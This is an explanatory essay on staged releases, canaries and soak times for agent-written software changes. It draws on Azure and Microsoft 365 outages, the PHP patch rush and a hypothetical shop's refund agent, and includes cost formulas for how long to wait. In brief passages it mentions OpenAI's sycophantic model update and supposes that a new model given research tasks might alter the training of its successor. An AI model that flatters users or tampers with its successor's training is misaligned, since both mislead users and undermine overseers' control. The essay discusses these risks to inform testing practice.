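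A combination of ordinary events can trigger a delayed error. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on September 30, 2026, that affected network management in 33 regions. Earlier, Microsoft had released a change that slowed how a shared service handled each request, with no visible harm. It had also temporarily paused operating-system updates for a group of network gateways. When the pause ended, many updates resumed almost at once. The gateways restarted and requested their settings from the service, which was now too slow to keep up. Microsoft fixed the problem more than four hours after it began by rolling back the earlier change. That change would have passed a trial of any length under normal load.

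### Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025

The fault that brought down Azure Front Door took only slightly longer to appear than the health checks waited. Front Door directs internet traffic to customers' websites and applications through more than 210 locations. Customers constantly change their settings, and Microsoft used to roll out each change worldwide in five to ten minutes, in stages, with a health check before each one. That speed was normal in the industry (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*).

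On October 29, two versions of Microsoft's software processed a sequence of setting changes, which produced faulty data. The servers loaded the data, kept working and reported that they were healthy, so the change moved from stage to stage until it had reached every location. After that, the servers cleaned up the old settings in the background, and a bug in that step made them crash.

The system kept a "last known good" copy of the settings so that it could roll back automatically, and it updated this copy whenever a rollout finished successfully. The faulty settings passed every health check, so the system saved them as the last known good copy before the first crash.

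The Azure Front Door outage lasted from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, almost eight and a half hours, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). It disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' sites (InfoQ, 2025). Restarting the servers was slow because another defect had discarded their stored settings, and rebuilding the settings for hundreds of thousands of customers took about four and a half hours.

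A saved state is only known to be good once any errors in it have had time to show. If the refund agent's errors take two weeks on average to show, a copy of its memory saved yesterday may already contain false notes, even if all of yesterday's checks passed. The shop needs to keep several older copies, going back further than the longest delay it expects. Microsoft has made it easier to return to any earlier good copy, and it now runs some critical services on separate servers with day-old settings, so a fault that shows within a day will appear elsewhere before it can reach them.

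On October 9, three weeks before the outage, Front Door's checks blocked some faulty data, but engineers then cleaned up the stuck records by hand, bypassing those checks. The data spread and caused failures mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now requires such clean-ups to go through the same stages as any other change.

### Making errors show sooner

After the October 29 outage, Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits. It also changed the software so that a server finishes all the work on new settings, including the clean-up, before it reports that it is healthy. The same crash would now happen before the health check instead of after it, and any fault from incompatible settings should show within ten seconds at each stage.

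Microsoft then added a separate process to each server, called the Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic. It loads every new set of settings first, and the rest of the server accepts them only if the Food Taster keeps running. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill in January 2026 in which engineers gave the Food Taster deliberately faulty settings. It crashed as intended, and the system halted the change within about five seconds without affecting customers.

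| | Before the outage | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a change to spread worldwide | 5–10 minutes | About 45 minutes | About 20 minutes, with 15 planned |
| When a fault like that of October 29 shows | After the health checks | Within 10 seconds at each stage | Within about 5 seconds in a drill |
| Recovery from a crash of a server's main process | About 4.5 hours on October 29 | About 1 hour | About 1 hour, with under 10 minutes planned |

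Microsoft first lengthened the wait, because it could do that immediately, then shortened it as faults began to show sooner. The Chinese version of Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gives up to 15 minutes for a single change. The figures are Microsoft's own, and a drill tests only the faults that engineers think to inject. Still, it makes sense for other operators to follow the same order, with a longer wait as a reasonable emergency measure while they look for a way to make faults show sooner.

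For the refund agent, making errors show sooner helps far more than waiting longer. If errors took an average of one day to show instead of 14, the shop would see nearly six of the ten errors made by day 2, instead of 0.7. By day 14, it would see 65 of the 70 made. The nightly check of payments against orders would reveal double refunds this quickly.

To catch wrong or missing refunds, the shop can email canary customers two days after a refund to ask whether the right amount arrived. Many won't answer, and those who were overpaid have a reason not to, but a customer who is still waiting for money will probably reply. To catch false notes before the customer writes again, an employee can check 50 of the new version's notes each day against the original conversations. The shop can also watch the log for a second payment call on the same order, which shows up within seconds.

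Each of these checks targets an error the shop already suspects. The shop still needs random audits to find other kinds, and it can start them on the first day of the canary.

When an error needs a trigger, the shop can cause the trigger itself. Advancing the clock in staging does this for scheduled events, but some triggers are worth causing in live work, where the services are real. During the canary, for example, the shop can place small orders of its own, ask the agent to refund them to an account the shop owns, and have a program discard the payment service's confirmation. If the agent pays twice, the shop finds the double refund on the first day and loses nothing, because both payments went to its own account. The shop would learn more about timeouts from twenty such orders than from weeks of ordinary traffic with few timeouts.

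Google could have found its fault the same way, by adding a policy with blank fields in one region while only that region had the new code. Someone would have had to think of blank fields, or have a program try thousands of odd policies at random. Microsoft has begun using the second method, called fuzz testing, on Front Door's settings. Fuzz testing suits structured data, where a program can generate every combination of missing and wrong values. The possible messages in a refund conversation can't be listed this way, although a language model can write many strange ones.

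### A fixed wait of 14 days

Some operators choose a fixed wait instead of calculating one. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI systems more capable.

The advantages of a fixed wait are that everybody knows in advance when it ends and a team under pressure can't shorten it to three days because the early results look good. But whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly problems with a new model show and on how much people use it in that time, since two weeks without use would reveal nothing. If problems take three days on average to show, 14 days of steady use would reveal 79% of those that occurred, compared with only 37% if they take 14 days on average.

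Anthropic could justify the length of the wait with a record, from earlier models, of when each problem first occurred and when somebody noticed it. The three faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 are a small and imperfect sample. Anthropic reversed or fixed them 34, 15 and four days after introducing them. Users complained before the fixes, so the problems showed sooner than that, but two of the three were still in place after 14 days. Claude Code also had a very large number of users, and a new model inside one company has far fewer people to notice problems.

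The record would be biased towards problems that show quickly, and would contain little information about triggers. Google's faulty code caused no trouble for 14 days, and would have stayed harmless for longer if nobody had changed a policy. For a new model, the trigger might be capabilities research, for example a task in which the model can alter the training of its successor. If the model does no such work during the wait, it will not encounter the trigger. To learn how the model behaves when it does, Anthropic would have to give it research tasks during the 14 days, in an environment where its changes have no effect on real training runs.

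## What waiting costs when agents make many changes

A company that releases a new model every few months can hold each one for 14 days without the waits overlapping. Changes to code and settings arrive much faster when agents write them. Suppose the shop's programming agents finish 20 changes a day, such as a new rule for late returns or a different retry setting, and the shop gives each change a three-day soak time.

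### Sixty changes at once

By Little's law, the number of changes under observation equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each is observed. After the first three days, the shop therefore has 20 × 3 = 60 changes under observation at any time. If wrong refunds increase on Thursday afternoon, any of the 60 could be the cause, and so could an older change whose fault took more than three days to appear.

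Engineers can find the faulty change by switching off half of the changes, checking whether the wrong refunds stop, and repeating this with the half that contains the fault. Six rounds are enough for 60 changes (2⁶ = 64). The search takes a few minutes if the error shows within a minute, but 18 days if the error takes three days to show. The shop can protect its customers sooner by switching off all 60 changes, but it then loses 59 harmless ones, and newer code may not work without them.

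Running one canary at a time, as Google advises, avoids this search. Besides the contaminated results, Google warns that tracking several canaries takes a lot of mental effort, which matters most in an emergency, when people have to reason quickly. But with 20 changes a day, running one at a time leaves only 72 minutes for each. If each canary ran for three days instead, the shop would release ten changes in a 30-day month and have 590 waiting. Google accepts that a team releasing 20 times a day needs much shorter canaries. In 72 minutes the shop would notice a crash, but not an error that only shows up in the month-end check.

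Releases on published schedules would also overlap at this pace. According to paddo, the hosting company Vercel moves a release through four six-hour stages, while Amazon takes most of a week to reach all its regions. With 20 changes a day, 20 would be under observation at once on Vercel's schedule and 100 on a five-day schedule.

### Ways to reduce the overlap

If the shop bundles three days' work into one release, it has only one release to observe. But if each change has a 2% chance of a fault, a bundle of 60 changes has a 70% chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70), compared with 33% for a daily bundle of 20. Rolling back a faulty bundle of 60 would also withdraw dozens of harmless changes. Google prefers small releases because they are easier to roll back and bring fixes to users sooner.

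Shorter waits for low-risk changes help more. If 15 of the day's changes wait an hour and the other five wait three days, only about 16 are under observation at once. But it is hard to know which changes are low-risk. In November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare changed some database permissions, which made a query return duplicate rows. The resulting file was too big for the program that read it, and the program crashed, causing an outage of nearly six hours, as paddo recounts. Many reviewers would have put a permissions change in the short queue. Sorting changes by what they can affect is safer than sorting them by how small they look. A one-line change to the refund agent's retry settings can cause double payments, which a long rewrite of a page that only the shop's staff see probably can't.

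The shop can separate overlapping changes by putting a feature flag on each of the 60 and turning each one on for its own random 5% of customers. If wrong refunds are more common among customers with a particular change than among those without it, that change is the likely cause. The average customer then has three changes, but any particular pair reaches only 0.25% of customers, or about 25 requests a day. Faults that need two changes together are therefore hard to find, and OpenAI's sycophantic update combined changes that had looked good separately. If each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop should also expect about three false alarms among 60 harmless changes.

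A flag helps only if engineers add it before the fault appears, because adding one during an outage requires another release. They also have to keep it long enough to cover late errors. If the shop keeps every flag for 90 days, it will have 1,800 of them, and someone has to remember what each one does.

Automatic analysis reduces the work of watching so many releases. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe the system at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders. At first, any failed check caused a rollback, so unreliable checks caused many unnecessary rollbacks. The company now lets only its most reliable checks roll back a release automatically. Others alert an engineer, and new checks only record their results until they have proved useful.

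In one type of fault at CloudKitchens, the canary looked healthier than the control group. The new version changed some shared data to a format only it could read, so the errors appeared in the old version, which the control group was running. The company now also follows whole orders across services, which can reveal this kind of damage. But its checks mostly measure failures, delays and missing traffic, so they would miss a refund that was processed normally but sent to the wrong person.

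### How many changes agents write, and how many fail

According to Stripe's *Minions*, the payments company merges more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week that agents wrote entirely and people reviewed. Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* puts the company's total for the previous year at well over a thousand merged pull requests a day. If the two periods are comparable, pull requests written entirely by agents make up less than a fifth of the total.

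Agents' share seems much higher at Vercel. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in June 2026 that coding agents started more than half of about six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. As paddo cautions, the total includes previews (trial copies of a site), so it doesn't measure how many changes reach the public.

Figures on failures are harder to interpret. CloudKitchens releases over 80% of its service updates through a canary, and over 95% of those on the critical path for fulfilling orders. In the third quarter of 2025, the canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases, 82% more than in the previous quarter, although canary releases rose by only 28%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to improvements in the canary system. They don't separate agents' changes from people's, and they say careful human inspection had so far prevented a decline in code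 quality.

A similar figure for Stripe probably has little to do with agents. According to paddo, who doesn't date the count, Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%. That is about 16 releases a day, the same rate listed on Stripe's home page, *Financial infrastructure for the internet*, in March 2023, before coding agents were widely used. Stripe didn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

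Two data sets from 2026 look more worrying. In June, the software company New Relic surveyed 200 engineering leaders. Of these, 78% reported more live incidents that they could trace to AI-generated code, although 94% rated such code better than human code at review. Faros AI, which analyses engineering data, found that the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. As paddo points out, neither company matched reviewed changes with their later failures.

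Without that match, nobody can tell whether agents write worse code or just more of it. If the shop goes from five changes a day to 20 and the share that are faulty stays at 2%, it will have four faults every ten days instead of one. Agents may also get easier tasks than people do, in which case a lower failure rate wouldn't show that they write better code. The shop can settle this for its own work by recording who or what wrote each change, what kind of change it was and whether it later failed, and then comparing similar changes.

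### Urgent fixes

Delaying a new feature usually means losing some convenience or revenue, but delaying a security patch leaves customers exposed to a flaw that attackers may know about. On October 21, 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind most websites, released an emergency fix for two flaws that let attackers take over a server. In *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, Krebs (2026) reported that nearly 70% of websites needed the update and that experts said attackers were already using the flaws. According to gHale (2026) in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged immediate patching the same day but had not itself seen any attacks. Operators had to weigh both reports when deciding that morning whether to spend a day testing the patch before installing it.

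The closest thing to a published rule for shortening the stages is CISA's catalogue of flaws under active attack, which sets deadlines for US civilian agencies to fix them, whether or not the attacks have succeeded. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA added the PHP flaws on Monday, October 26, and set the deadline for Thursday. CISA also advised organisations to take a system offline if they couldn't update it immediately, and said that a web application firewall, which filters out hostile requests, might protect some systems temporarily.

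The operator has to finish by the deadline but can choose the stages. In three days, the shop could run the patched software on one server for an hour, on 5% of its servers overnight and on a quarter of them for a day before updating the rest. A firewall rule could make the wait safer, and Cloudflare added such rules for its customers within hours of the disclosure. By October 27, companies had reported thousands of failed attacks but no confirmed successful one. So an operator who had spent a day on testing would probably have come to no harm, though nobody could have known that on October 21.

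Patching can also cause an outage. On November 17, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal classified network during what it called scheduled routine maintenance, which can include patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The alert was almost four weeks old when the network went down, so there should have been time to try the patches on a few machines first.

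Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages within the same week. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were to blame. The administration said it had no indication that the outages were connected. Even if they were not, organisations are under pressure to patch. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. When something breaks, an organisation that installed hundreds of fixes at once has the same difficulty as the shop with its 60 changes.

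Microsoft's own outage, which began on November 12, came from a July update to the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its email and office software. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the update passed its load tests, which had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the outage was triggered by a combination of reduced capacity, extra traffic from the Teams chat service and the North American peak, each within the normal range. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

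This outage shows how a late fault gets harder to reverse as other work accumulates, though Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused it. The company's usual rollback tools and feature flags couldn't quickly remove a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour.

### The case for speed and the case for waiting

The strongest advocates of fast release work with software that agents can repair as quickly as they write it. At OpenAI, a team of three engineers, later seven, used agents to produce about 1,500 merged pull requests in five months and wrote no code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) explains in *Harness engineering* that the team keeps few checks that can block a change because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that having so few checks would be irresponsible for a team producing few changes.

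The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, most of them colleagues who could report a bug and carry on. The refund agent's mistakes are much harder to correct. An agent might repair a faulty refund rule in ten minutes, but the wrong customers would still have the money.

Stripe is better evidence that a company can be both fast and reliable, since it handles real payments. In the year when it merged over a thousand pull requests a day, its most important services were available 99.9996% of the time, or all but about two minutes of the year. But availability doesn't measure whether every payment was correct, and Stripe also has people review the code that agents write.

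The evidence supports waiting only when people or software monitor the release in the meantime. When CloudKitchens ran in a single region and released each new version quickly to every customer, bad deployments triggered well over 75% of its outages. It later expanded to three regions and waited 60 minutes between them so that engineers could stop a bad release, but many bad releases still reached the third region unnoticed. By contrast, Microsoft's Gandalf system was still monitoring the canary stage when an update crashed machines one to three days after installation. With a one-hour wait, that update would have reached many more machines.

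### Whether to wait one more day

The shop can decide by comparing what another day's wait is likely to save with what the day costs. Let q be the chance that a change has a fault nobody has found, and h the chance that such a fault would show during the next day. H is the harm the fault would do after a full release, d the harm it does in one day at the present small share, and c the cost of the day's delay. If the change is faulty, releasing it now costs H, while waiting a day first costs d + (1 − h) × H on average. The shop should therefore wait if

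q × (h × H − d) > c

Suppose a programming agent has rewritten a shop's rule for which returns qualify for a refund, and the shop is trying the new rule on 5% of requests. One in 20 similar changes has had a serious fault, so q starts at 5%. A faulty rule would wrongly pay £40 on 1% of requests, which comes to £4,000 a day after a full release and £200 a day at 5%. At either stage, the shop audits the same number of the new rule's decisions each day and has a 20% chance per day of finding the fault. After a full release, the fault would therefore last five days and cost £20,000 on average. Delay costs £110 a day, of which £90 is for staff work that the new rule would save and £20 is for tracking another unfinished release.

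With these figures, waiting another day saves £3,800 if the rule is faulty (0.2 × £20,000 − £200). Each day without a sign of trouble makes a fault less likely.

| Clean days so far | Chance of a fault | Expected saving from one more day | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | £190 | £110 |
| 1 | 4.0% | £154 | £110 |
| 2 | 3.3% | £124 | £110 |
| 3 | 2.6% | £100 | £110 |

The shop should release the rule after three clean days, but that number depends heavily on the starting chance of a fault. If 1% of such changes were faulty, the first day of waiting would save only £38, and the shop should release the rule immediately. If 20% were faulty, it should wait ten days. The shop can get a usable estimate of this chance only from its own record of which agent-written changes failed.

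Delaying a security patch is dangerous, so the shop should measure the delay in hours. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker gets in and causes £500,000 of damage. Waiting then costs about £210 an hour on average. Suppose also that the patch has a 5% chance of breaking the website, which would cost £20,000, and that a small trial would reveal 80% of such faults in its first hour. Ignoring the small harm from the trial itself, that hour saves about £800 on average, so it is worth the wait. If the first hour reveals no fault, the chance that the patch has one falls to about 1%. A second hour would then save only about £100, even if it revealed half of the remaining faults, so the shop should install the patch everywhere after the first.

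Deciding each day whether to wait one more day can go wrong when the evidence arrives on a fixed date. Suppose the audits can't detect a fault in the refund rule, but the bookkeeper's check in six days certainly will. The formula gives no reason to wait on any of the first five days, because one more day would reveal nothing. But over the six days, a faulty rule would cost £24,000 after a full release, compared with £1,200 at a 5% rollout. If the chance of a fault is also 5%, waiting for the check saves £1,140 on average and costs £660, so the shop should keep the rule at a 5% rollout until the bookkeeper has finished.
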